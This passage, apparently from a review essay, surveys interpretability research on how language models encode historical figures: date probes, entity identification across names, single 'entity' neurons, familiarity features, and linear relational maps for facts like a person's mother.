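Errors of this size would hide the order within a century even if the underlying timeline were perfectly smooth. Suppose that a probe tracks the true dates equally well everywhere and its errors are the same size in every period. A regression probe also pulls its guesses towards the average, and correcting for that gives errors with a variance of $\sigma^2(1-R^2)/R^2$, where $\sigma$ is 482 years. The correlation to expect within a century is then

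$$r \approx \frac{29}{\sqrt{29^2 + \sigma^2 (1-R^2)/R^2}}.$$

This comes to 0.13 for Llama-2-7B, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.12 for the vectors with one entry per person, close to the measured values of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.14. Pure century labels would give a correlation of zero. The weak ordering therefore doesn't show that the activations contain only century labels, because a continuous but very blurred timeline would produce an equally weak ordering.

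That weakens one of Barenholtz's arguments but not the main one, since the static vectors fit the same description. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that could be predicted from a person's century. The overall $R^2$ fell to zero, but this would also happen if the model had a genuine timeline. A new probe could still predict the order of people within a century, though only weakly ($r = 0.13$). The correlation fell to 0.03 when Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, but stayed at 0.13 when a random component of the same size was removed instead. So most of the little that Llama-2 encodes about order within a century is also in the static vectors.

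### When whole periods are missing

Barenholtz also made the missing-century test harder by dividing the people into five groups of roughly equal size by year of death and leaving out one group at a time. The first group covers everyone who died before about 1150, and the others cover between 205 and 235 years each. Over all five groups, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia. It was −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the vectors with one entry per person, all worse than guessing the average.

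The single $R^2$ figure combines two kinds of task. For the three middle groups, the training data included people from before and after the gap. Llama-2's median errors on these groups were 133, 108 and 97 years, close to its usual 101, and GloVe's were between 156 and 183. For the earliest and latest groups, the probe had to predict dates outside the range it was trained on, and Llama-2's median errors were 509 and 337 years. Since $R^2$ squares the errors, these two groups probably dominate the total. But a linear probe would probably fail on them even if the timeline were orderly. If dates lie along a curve, as Karkada and colleagues found for years, a linear probe fitted to one part of the curve will be inaccurate beyond it.

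The language models don't do very well on the middle groups either. Always guessing the middle of the missing period would give a median error of about 55 years. Llama-2's errors are nearly twice that, although it isn't given the period.

Still, this is the only test of dates in which the transformers clearly do better than the vectors with one entry per person. Those vectors had matched Llama-2 when the test people came from familiar periods. Perhaps the direction that distinguishes earlier from later people is more consistent across periods in a transformer. The advantage is small, and with only five groups it is too early to conclude much from it.

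### What the comparison leaves out

Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding doesn't show that language models have an internal model of the world, not that they lack one. The most important limit the paper gives for the comparison is that someone has already matched each Wikipedia2Vec vector to the right person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the person from the text of a name. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof that, once the person is given, fixed associations are enough to estimate when that person lived about as well as Llama-2-7B does.

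This limit matters to whether a model represents Mary Shelley, because much of representing her would involve getting from "Mary" and "Shelley" to one particular woman and keeping her apart from her mother and husband. The dates improve when the identity is known, from 0.65 with averaged words in Wikipedia2Vec to 0.80 with one vector per person. Llama-2 somehow achieves a similar improvement by processing the name. This supports the view that it assembles information about individuals, even if that information consists of associations.

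The test also favoured the vectors. They come from Wikipedia, which covers nearly everyone in the dataset, and the people who have a vector are easier to date. Llama-2-7B itself scores 0.82 on those people and 0.68 on the rest. Barenholtz also did not test any model larger than Llama-2-7B, although Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose with model size and their strongest claims are based on the 70-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and Tegmark do not seem to have published a reply.

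The comparison doesn't show whether models use what the probes find, so interventions provide separate evidence. Heinzerling and Inui ran interventions on people's years of birth, which are closer to the topic of historical figures than the time neurons are. They asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activation at the end of the name. Then they looked for a few directions in the activations that varied with the year the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Seven directions were enough to predict that year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. With shuffled years, the method found nothing.

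Next they changed the activations of people they had not used for fitting, by adding a multiple of one direction around the name, in five neighbouring layers. The unaltered model correctly gave Popper's year of birth as 1902. As they pushed harder along one of the directions, the answer moved to 1929, then 1957, 1964 and 1968, and finally to 2012, after his death. Pushing the other way only moved it back to the early 1880s. Across 100 people, the correlation between the size of the push and the year in the answer averaged 0.84. This is good evidence that the model uses the information when it states a year of birth, so the information counts as a representation and not merely an encoding.

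It is less clear what the direction represents. The same push also moved the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. A later death is reasonable for someone born later, but the edits also affected unrelated properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, edits had an average correlation of 0.65 with the property they were meant to change and 0.53 with others, such as a city's population. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of what they found is a general direction for larger and smaller numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the averages were further apart, at 0.85 and 0.58, which suggests that this model also has representations more specific to each property.

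These experiments don't settle the dispute over word associations, because a model could also use associations to produce its answers. Barenholtz proposes testing cases in which a person's date conflicts with the words around the name. For example, the name of a modern biographer of Mary Shelley often appears near Byron's and Godwin's, so a static vector built from nearby words might place the biographer too early. If a model's activations put the biographer in the right period and a static vector did not, the difference would be hard to explain by word associations.

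### Alive or dead in a given year

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, report that Llama has no reliable encoding of the year a person died, which seems at first to contradict Gurnee and Tegmark. Their starting point was role-play, in which a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, arguably shouldn't know who became president in 1989. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B about presidents who took office after its character's death, it declined to answer only 18.7% of the time. Playing Marie Curie, it first said it didn't know who the 46th president was, then claimed that her husband had told her.

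To find out why, they fitted two kinds of probe. The first classified 2,000 people as dead or alive. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the prompt asked for information about the person, and about 85% when the prompt told the model to role-play that person. The second predicted whether a person was alive in a given year, using the activation at the end of a prompt that named both, as in "Tell me something about" someone in 1965. They fitted separate probes for years at different distances from the person's death, up to 30 years either side. The probes were less accurate for years closer to the death, with or without role-play. A second model, Gemma-2-9b, showed the same pattern.

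This is a much finer test than Gurnee and Tegmark's. Their figures died over a span of three thousand years, and the median error of the probe on Llama-2-7B is about 95 years for the full test set. A probe with errors that large could not distinguish five years before a death from five years after it, so the two results are compatible. The task is also different, since the model has to recall when the person died and compare that with the year in the prompt. A request for general information does not particularly call for that comparison. Each of Bai and colleagues' yearly probes also had fewer than 400 training examples, compared with about 30,000 for Gurnee and Tegmark, so a lack of data may explain some of the failure.

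Bai and colleagues also fitted a regression probe for the release dates of artworks between 1950 and 2020. The correlation was 0.87 overall, but never much above 0.3 within five-year windows. They conclude that the model encodes time in relative rather than exact terms. As with centuries, the size of the probe's error may explain the low correlations more simply. The typical error was 7.3 years, while dates within a five-year window have a standard deviation of only 1.4 years, so one would expect a correlation of around 0.2.

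When asked directly in which year someone died, Llama-3.1 answered correctly about 91% of the time, or 84% when it was playing that person. The exact year must therefore be stored somewhere in the model in a form it can use, even though the probes could not recover it. A likely explanation is that the activation at a name encodes a rough period, and that the model retrieves the exact year only when a question requires it.

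## Whether one person has one internal representation

When Barenholtz compared Llama-2 with static vectors, someone had already matched each vector to the right person. A language model has to work out who is meant from a name and the words around it. One person can have several names, and several people can share a name, as with the two women called Mary Godwin. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, call these problems variability and ambiguity. If a model has one internal representation of Mary Shelley, her different names should lead to similar activations, and a name she shares with someone else should lead to different activations depending on whom the text is about.

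### Sorting mentions by entity

Sakata and colleagues measured the ambiguity of a name by how evenly its uses divide among its bearers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the name's uses that refer to bearer $i$. In their data "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, so its $H$ is 0.22. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, a town in Mississippi 6 times and a parliamentary constituency 6 times, so its $H$ is 1.20.

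To measure how much an entity's names vary, they took each pair of its names, counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer name. By this measure, "Mary Shelley" is 0.58 away from "Mary Godwin", her name before marriage, but only 0.23 away from "Percy Shelley", her husband's name. A system that relied on spelling would therefore treat the names of two different people as more alike than two names for the same person.

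They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral on about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. When a model processes a name, it has no access to the words that follow, so they gave the model each sentence twice and saved the activation at the end of the name in the second copy. They then reduced each activation to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Without this reduction, even random vectors got almost perfect scores because they had thousands of dimensions.

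To score the result, they averaged the activations for each entity and assigned every mention to the nearest average. If Mary Shelley were one of the entities, inverse purity would be the share of her mentions assigned to her own average. Purity would be the share of mentions in her cluster that belong to the most common entity there, which should be her. They combined the two into a single score between 0 and 1 and summarised how it changed as names became more difficult.

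The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 on variable ones, well above fastText and random vectors. In Llama-2-7B, the layers raised the score for ambiguous names from 0.38 for the looked-up vectors to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but had separated by that layer. The score for variable names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 and then fell in later layers, perhaps because those layers are used more for predicting the next word. Very dissimilar names for the same thing remained difficult. The same model scored 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also called Taugrés.

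However, the baselines were easy to beat. None of them used the rest of the sentence, so they could not have separated Georgia the country from Georgia the state, even when the sentence contained a clue such as "Atlanta". A baseline that averaged the static vectors of the surrounding words might have separated many of these mentions by topic alone. The discriminant analysis also used the correct labels to choose its directions, so its scores, like a probe's, show that mentions can be separated by entity, but not that entity is the main way their activations differ. Sakata and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect whether a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama if one of them is missing from the data.

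They also asked Llama-2-7B where organisations had their headquarters and when they were founded, using different names for the same organisation. On average, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers for 20 organisations whose own names were similar to each other, and 39% for 20 whose own names were very different. This fits the idea that a model answers inconsistently when it fails to connect two names, but unusual names may also be rarer in the training text.

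An intervention gave more direct evidence. The researchers took the activation from a mention of an entity, such as San Diego, and inserted it at the "X" in a prompt asking whether X referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later layers could use the inserted activation to identify the entity, at least when given only two candidates. But entities that formed cleaner clusters were only slightly easier to identify this way, with a correlation of about 0.18.

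### Regenerating a whole name

If a model gathers a person's name into one activation, it might be able to write out the name from that activation alone. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this with models from the Pythia and Phi families. A model may receive "Mandelbrot", one of their examples, as the tokens "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". They saved the activation at the last token and inserted it at the model's input, in place of the vector the model would normally look up. Next to it they put a second vector, which they had trained to prompt the model to write out the name, without changing the model itself.

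The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The success rate was only 9% for arbitrary sequences of three tokens, so the models condense names in a way that they don't condense text in general. How often a name appeared in training text mattered more than how many tokens it had. When the original sentence was available to copy from, the best result was 93%. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's activation, which many other experiments read, does not usually contain the whole name. A model may not need to store "Mary" in the activation at "Shelley" if attention can fetch it from the preceding token.

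Reproducing a name is also different from identifying what it refers to. If the text had "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City", the test counted this as a mistake. A model with exactly the same activation for both names would do badly on this test, although it would be the clearest case of one representation for one entity.

The information needed to write a name also seems to differ from the information that connects it with facts. Morand and colleagues found that averaging the activations of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reproduce, but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country. They also applied their method to every layer of Phi-2 as it processed the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At the word "Lights", the model reproduced "City of Lights" from the activation at layer 21 and "Paris" from the one at layer 26. "The author of *Frankenstein*"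 would have to lead to Mary Shelley in a similar way, but this is one example about a city.

### Neurons for individual entities

The clearest sign that a model has one representation of a person would be a component that responds to that person under any name and that the model uses to answer questions about them. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for single neurons like this, which they call entity cells, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). The term comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or thing.

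They chose 200 well-known entities, including 48 people, from a set of questions called PopQA. For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each neuron's activity as $z$, the number of standard deviations above its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, and gave the neuron a stability score:

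$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with $z$ values of 9 and 11 on two prompts scores 100, while one with values of 2 and 20 scores only about 13, despite its higher average, because its activation depends too much on the rest of the prompt. The highest-scoring neuron in the network became the candidate for that entity.

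In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. Yona and colleagues suggest that the early layers turn the tokens of a name into a single identity. The score may account for part of this pattern. It is higher for neurons whose activations depend less on the rest of the prompt, and in the early layers the model has had less chance to mix that text into the activation at the name.

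The ranking is also fragile, because the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with $z$ values of 1.00 and 1.01 hardly responds to the name, yet would score about 200. The case for entity cells therefore depends on the experiments in which the researchers changed the neurons' activity.

Yona and colleagues first multiplied a neuron's activity by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. The top neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2. At −3, a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the matching neuron caused this kind of selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recalling the facts. That is a little too strong, because a negative factor reverses a neuron's contribution. The model might still recall the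 facts if the contribution were only removed.

Their second experiment tried to supply an identity that was missing from the text. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activity at "X" to an average over many entities. Then they set one neuron to a value typical of a particular entity, such as Obama. An attempt counted as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Activating the correct neuron succeeded on 63.3% of the questions, while using another entity's neuron, or the average alone, succeeded on 1.8%. Activating the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

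The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is large, but the researchers selected both the entities and the questions. They used only the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. Of the 262 questions about those entities, they kept the 109 that the model answered correctly when given the name. For each entity they also tried nine intervention strengths, from 1 to 200, and reported the best result, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. The experiment shows that one neuron can be enough to retrieve facts about some famous entities, but the success rate for an arbitrary person would probably be much lower.

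### Misspellings and shared words

Yona and colleagues also repeated the search with other forms of some names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts. These forms consist of different tokens, so the neurons were responding to more than a particular string of letters. This is good evidence that the model handles variation in how a name is written, though it covers only a few names.

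The evidence on ambiguity is less favourable. In the full list of neurons, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In all three pairs the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activity at the last token of the name. Those neurons may be responding to the word "Troy" or "Madrid" in any name where it appears.

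This is a particular concern for people who share a surname. No two of the 48 people on the list do, so the experiment did not test a pair like Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley. Among the writers on the list, the neurons for Edgar Allan Poe, Bertrand Russell and T. S. Eliot passed the suppression test, and the one for Mark Twain did not. Overall, the neurons for 26 of the 48 people passed.

The results also vary between models. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but the interventions had weaker effects. Yona and colleagues give these results for four models from other developers:

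| Model | Entities passing suppression (of 200) | Of these, passing activation | Other forms of a name with the same top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

For comparison, 75 of the 131 entities in Qwen2.5-7B passed the activation test. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also worsened answers about the control entity, so the effect was less selective. The top neurons in these four models were generally spread over more layers and deeper ones. These models may still identify people through combinations of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. The clustering results suggest this, because Sakata and colleagues could separate entities well in Llama-3 and Mistral.

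### Familiar names and a misattributed paper

A model can also respond to a name as familiar without having much information about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal for this in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, and in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

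$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $a_j(x)$ is its strength. On any given input, most features have a strength of zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest. They then looked for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, and found them for all four types of entity. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

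In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan and the "unknown" feature for the misspelt "Michael Joordan". In Qwen2.5, misspelling Obama's name usually did not change his top neuron. These findings from different models are compatible, because a neuron could respond to a person's misspelt name while other parts of the model represented the spelling as unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model used these features by adding a multiple of either feature to the activation at the end of a name. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Adding the "unknown"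 feature also made later attention heads, including those that normally retrieve facts from the name, give it less weight.

These features distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones but do not identify anyone, since the same feature is active for Michael Jordan and for a Beatles song. The definition of "known" is also loose, because a novelist would count as known if the model got her birthplace and nationality right, even if it had no information about anything she wrote.

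In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mistake of this kind in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features leading the model to decline were active by default when a user asked it a question, and that features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model credited him with a famous paper on classifying images with neural networks that he did not co-write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined.

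The features for familiar names were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the question about Karpathy, and activating them made it invent an answer about Batson. The explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and some did not work as expected. For instance, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

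The mistake about Karpathy shows that a model can recognize a person's name without knowing which papers that person wrote. His name is associated with deep learning, and the paper is famous in that field. An answer based on those associations was plausible but wrong. Crediting *Frankenstein* to Percy Shelley could be the same kind of error. To answer correctly, the model needs the specific link between a work and its author, not just a signal that the name is familiar.

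### An access point for facts

These interventions can show whether later layers use the information at a person's name, which the probes for year of death cannot. When changing one neuron for Obama reduces recall of facts about him but not about Trump, later layers must be responding to that neuron. The neuron can therefore count as a representation of which entity the text is about, and not merely an encoding.

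The neuron need not represent everything the model has stored about Obama. A neuron contributes one fixed vector, multiplied by a single number. His wife's name and his birthplace can't both be read off that number without further processing, so other parts of the network must link the identity to each fact. Similarly, a library's catalogue number can lead a reader to a biography of Mary Shelley, but it contains nothing about her mother.

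The neuron also supplied only part of the information used in the activation experiment. Yona and colleagues added its activity to an average over many entities, the question specified the relation, such as "spouse", and the rest of the network had to combine them. Even if a neuron responded to Mary Shelley under all her names and never to Percy, that would not show how the model gets from her to *Frankenstein* or to Mary Wollstonecraft.

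## How a model gets from a person to a related person or work

To complete "Mary Shelley's mother was" with "Mary Wollstonecraft", a model has to combine what it holds about Shelley with the word "mother", because a neuron that responds to Shelley's name doesn't contain her mother's name. Researchers have a rough account of where in the network this happens. They have also tested whether each relation, such as the one from a person to their mother, can be described by one simple operation that is the same for everybody. This works well for some relations but very poorly for parents.

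### From the name to the answer

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the standard account to Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) and Mor Geva and colleagues (2023). Meng's team used interventions to locate facts in the feed-forward steps of the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Geva's team described how the model gets from there to an answer.

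*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) summarises the process in three stages. First, the feed-forward steps add many of a person's attributes to the activation at the end of the name, and what they add depends mostly on the name rather than the text before it. Second, attention carries the relation, such as "mother", to the last position in the prompt. Third, attention heads extract the requested attribute and bring it to that position, where the model produces the next token.

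Later work has complicated this account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall* cites findings that several mechanisms contribute additively to an answer. Researchers have also isolated the information about the relation at the last token and moved it to another prompt.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain why it might be efficient to gather attributes at the name. In their theory, the vector for a person is a sum with one term for each relation:

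$$s \approx \sum_r v_r(a_r)$$

Here $a_r$ is the answer for relation $r$, such as the name of the person's mother, and $v_r(a_r)$ is the vector for that answer. The feed-forward step then picks out the term for the relation in the question. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way with vectors whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of people.

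They also trained small transformers on artificial facts and found roughly this arrangement. When they froze the feed-forward step and supplied suitable vectors for a new set of facts, the step retrieved those facts too. It had evidently learned to select an attribute by relation, rather than to store the facts. Large models may both store facts and select among them. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the early and middle layers look up a person's attributes, and that the model then uses the relation to select from them.

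### One map for everybody's mother

If attributes are present side by side in an activation, a single matrix might be able to extract the same attribute from anyone's. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this, mainly on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Their linear relational map is

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

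where $s$ is the activation at the last token of a person's name in one of the earlier layers, and $o$ is the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In the model itself, many layers of nonlinear processing lie between the two. Call that processing $F$, so that $o = F(s)$.

The matrix $W$ comes from the Jacobian of $F$, a table of how the output responds to small changes in the input. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number in $o$ changes as the $j$th number in $s$ changes. Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian $J_i$ for eight people, each in a prompt that gave the other seven as examples, and averaged the results:

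$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

Unlike a probe, this map needs no training, because it approximates the model's own processing. The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes, so the map multiplies it by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

A small example for "mother of" shows how the map works. The numbers are invented, each vector has only two of them, $\beta$ is 1, and there are two example people instead of eight. Averaging their Jacobians gives

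$$W = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.8\\ 2.2 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.2\\ 1.8 & 0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that $b$ is $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that the first number in the output is the score for the token "Mary", and the second is the score for "Elizabeth", since Percy Shelley's mother was Elizabeth Pilfold. If Mary Shelley's activation is $(1, 3)$ and Percy's is $(3, 1)$, then

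$$W\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix} + b = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} + b = \begin{pmatrix}2\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The map predicts "Mary" for her and "Elizabeth" for him. Its faithfulness is the share of new people for whom its top token matches the full model's. Hernandez and colleagues counted only facts that the full model got right.

Their other measure, causality, uses the map in reverse to change the model's answer. To make the model name Elizabeth as Mary Shelley's mother, the output has to change by $(2, 6) - (4, 2) = (-2, 4)$. Applying the inverse of $W$ gives the change to make in the activation:

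$$\Delta s = W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The researchers add this to the activation at the name and run the rest of the real model. The edit succeeds if the model's top token becomes "Elizabeth", and causality is the share of edits that succeed. In this example the edit turns Mary's activation into Percy's, because the activation's two numbers can't encode anything else about her. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the researchers inverted only the strongest directions of $W$, so an edit can leave much of the activation unchanged.

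Adding a fixed vector without the matrix, as in the word analogies, reproduced the model's answers less well than the full map. The map was also much less faithful when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the looked-up vectors, before any layer had processed them. This fits the account in which the layers add a person's attributes to the name.

### Mothers, fathers and authors

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts and associations. In GPT-J, the maps were over 60% faithful for almost half of the relations. But no method they tried was more than 6% faithful for the relation between a company and its CEO, although the model could name 69 of the CEOs (about 90 according to their table of counts).

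Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurements of faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model. The table shows some of the results, with the number of different answers in the dataset:

| From | To | Different answers | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Person | Native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
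| Singer | Band | 21 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Product | Company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Superhero | Archenemy | 90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Person | Mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Person | Father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company | CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Neither study tested authorship. None of the 47 relations is between books and authors. The closest are the relation from a singer to a band, which has only 21 pairs, and the relation from a product to the company that makes it.

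The scores for parents are low even though the scoring is lenient. Only the first token of the answer counts, and the 962 mothers' names begin with just 380 different tokens in GPT-J. Mary Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft, so a map that repeated Shelley's own first name would be scored as correct.

A map built from eight people contains nothing about anyone else's mother, so if it works for a new person, the activation at that person's name must already carry information about who the mother is. If it fails, that activation may lack the information or hold it in a form that one matrix can't extract, or the model may look it up in later layers after processing the word "mother". Hernandez and colleagues suspect that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer, and that it uses a more complicated process across several layers.

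A lack of examples is probably not the main reason, since the scores for most relations began to level off after about five. But memory limits kept Hernandez and colleagues from using more than eight on GPT-J, so a map fitted to many more examples of mothers might still do better.

The causality scores suggest that the maps for parents capture some information about them. Edits made GPT-J name the chosen mother 39% of the time, although the same kind of map predicted its answers only 14% of the time. The evidence is stronger for relations with higher scores. After one edit, GPT-J continued "Chris Martin is the lead singer of" with "Foo Fighters" instead of "Coldplay". The information at a singer's name therefore counts as a representation of the band. However, Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximize causality, so the scores may be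 somewhat too high.

### Why some relations are easier to extract

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two names in each fact occurred in the same stretch of training text, for about two dozen factual relations. The logarithm of a relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality of its map. In GPT-J, average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,100 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

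The OLMo developers also publish copies of their models from earlier in training. Relations with high enough counts already had good maps after 41 billion of about two trillion tokens, so frequency seems to matter more than the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues didn't train models on altered text, though, so something else about common facts could be responsible.

Co-occurrence counts ignore what a passage says about the two names, so the result supports the view that the models' factual knowledge develops from word associations. But the resulting maps distinguish a capital from a currency, so training must also use the words that state the relation.

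An average for a relation can hide large differences between people. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to use how well the map worked for a fact to estimate how often a name occurred in the training text. Princess Diana's name occurred 27,094 times. The program estimated 5,826 using the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but only 131 using the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

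Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict a map's faithfulness without using the relation at all. They put names into the prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the Jacobians for several entities of the same type, such as other people. Applying that average to one person's activation, after subtracting the activations of the others, gives a ranking of the tokens that the name evokes:

$$\mathrm{lens}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

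They then checked how high this ranking placed the model's answer to a question such as what the person's native language is. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the answer's rank predicted how faithful the map for each relation would be, with a rank correlation of 0.74. How often the two names occurred in the same document predicted this less well, with a correlation of 0.46. Merullo and colleagues counted shorter stretches of text and predicted causality rather than faithfulness, so the two results don't conflict.

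The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69 in the six other models, and it can depend on small details of the prompt. Adding a line break before the name raised it from 0.34 to 0.66 in Qwen3-8B.

Rohweder and colleagues' explanation is that a map works when the answer is already among the things the model associates with a name. To check this without the lens, they had OLMo-3-7B write freely about each person. It mentioned an athlete's sport 69% of the time, but a person's father only 11% and mother 10%. However, the maps for parents were less faithful than the lens predicted. They attribute this to the hundreds of possible answers, almost all of them unique to one person.

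These findings support different predictions about authorship. Mary Shelley is known mainly for *Frankenstein*, and the two names often occur together, which should make the book easy to extract from her activation. But there are even more books than mothers, and nearly every book has a different title, which should make extraction harder. The dataset's averages may also be a poor guide to Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, because she was a famous writer herself.

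Some of the failures may come from confusing the person with someone else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among the top five tokens, which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. The end of the name seems to have the most influence, as with the neuron shared by Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, so some of what Mary Shelley's activation encodes may be about Percy Shelley.

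### What the map leaves to the offset

$W$ does not seem to be the relation itself, an operation that turns any person into that person's mother. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by combining the offset $b$ from one relation with the term $\beta W s$ from another, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The normal map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. The matrix for largest cities, combined with the offset for capitals, also gave 12 correct capitals, while the offset alone gave none.

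The offset therefore seems to determine which relation the answer belongs to, and the other term supplies information about the particular country. Two relations about athletes gave similar results. A linear relational map thus looks more like a way of filtering what the model associates with a name by the kind of answer required than a rule for getting from one entity to another. Swapping "mother" and "father" would have been the best test, since both answers are people's names, but those maps almost never gave the right parent even without a swap.

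The maps also do not fully explain how models use relations in general. Hernandez and colleagues found that rewording a question hardly changed the results for the four relations they checked. But *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which uses a different measure, found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording.

A linear map produces an output for any activation, including one for a person the model has never encountered. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this can lead models to make things up. They asked four chat models about invented people, places and things. The more linear the relation, the more often the models gave an answer instead of saying they didn't know, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations.

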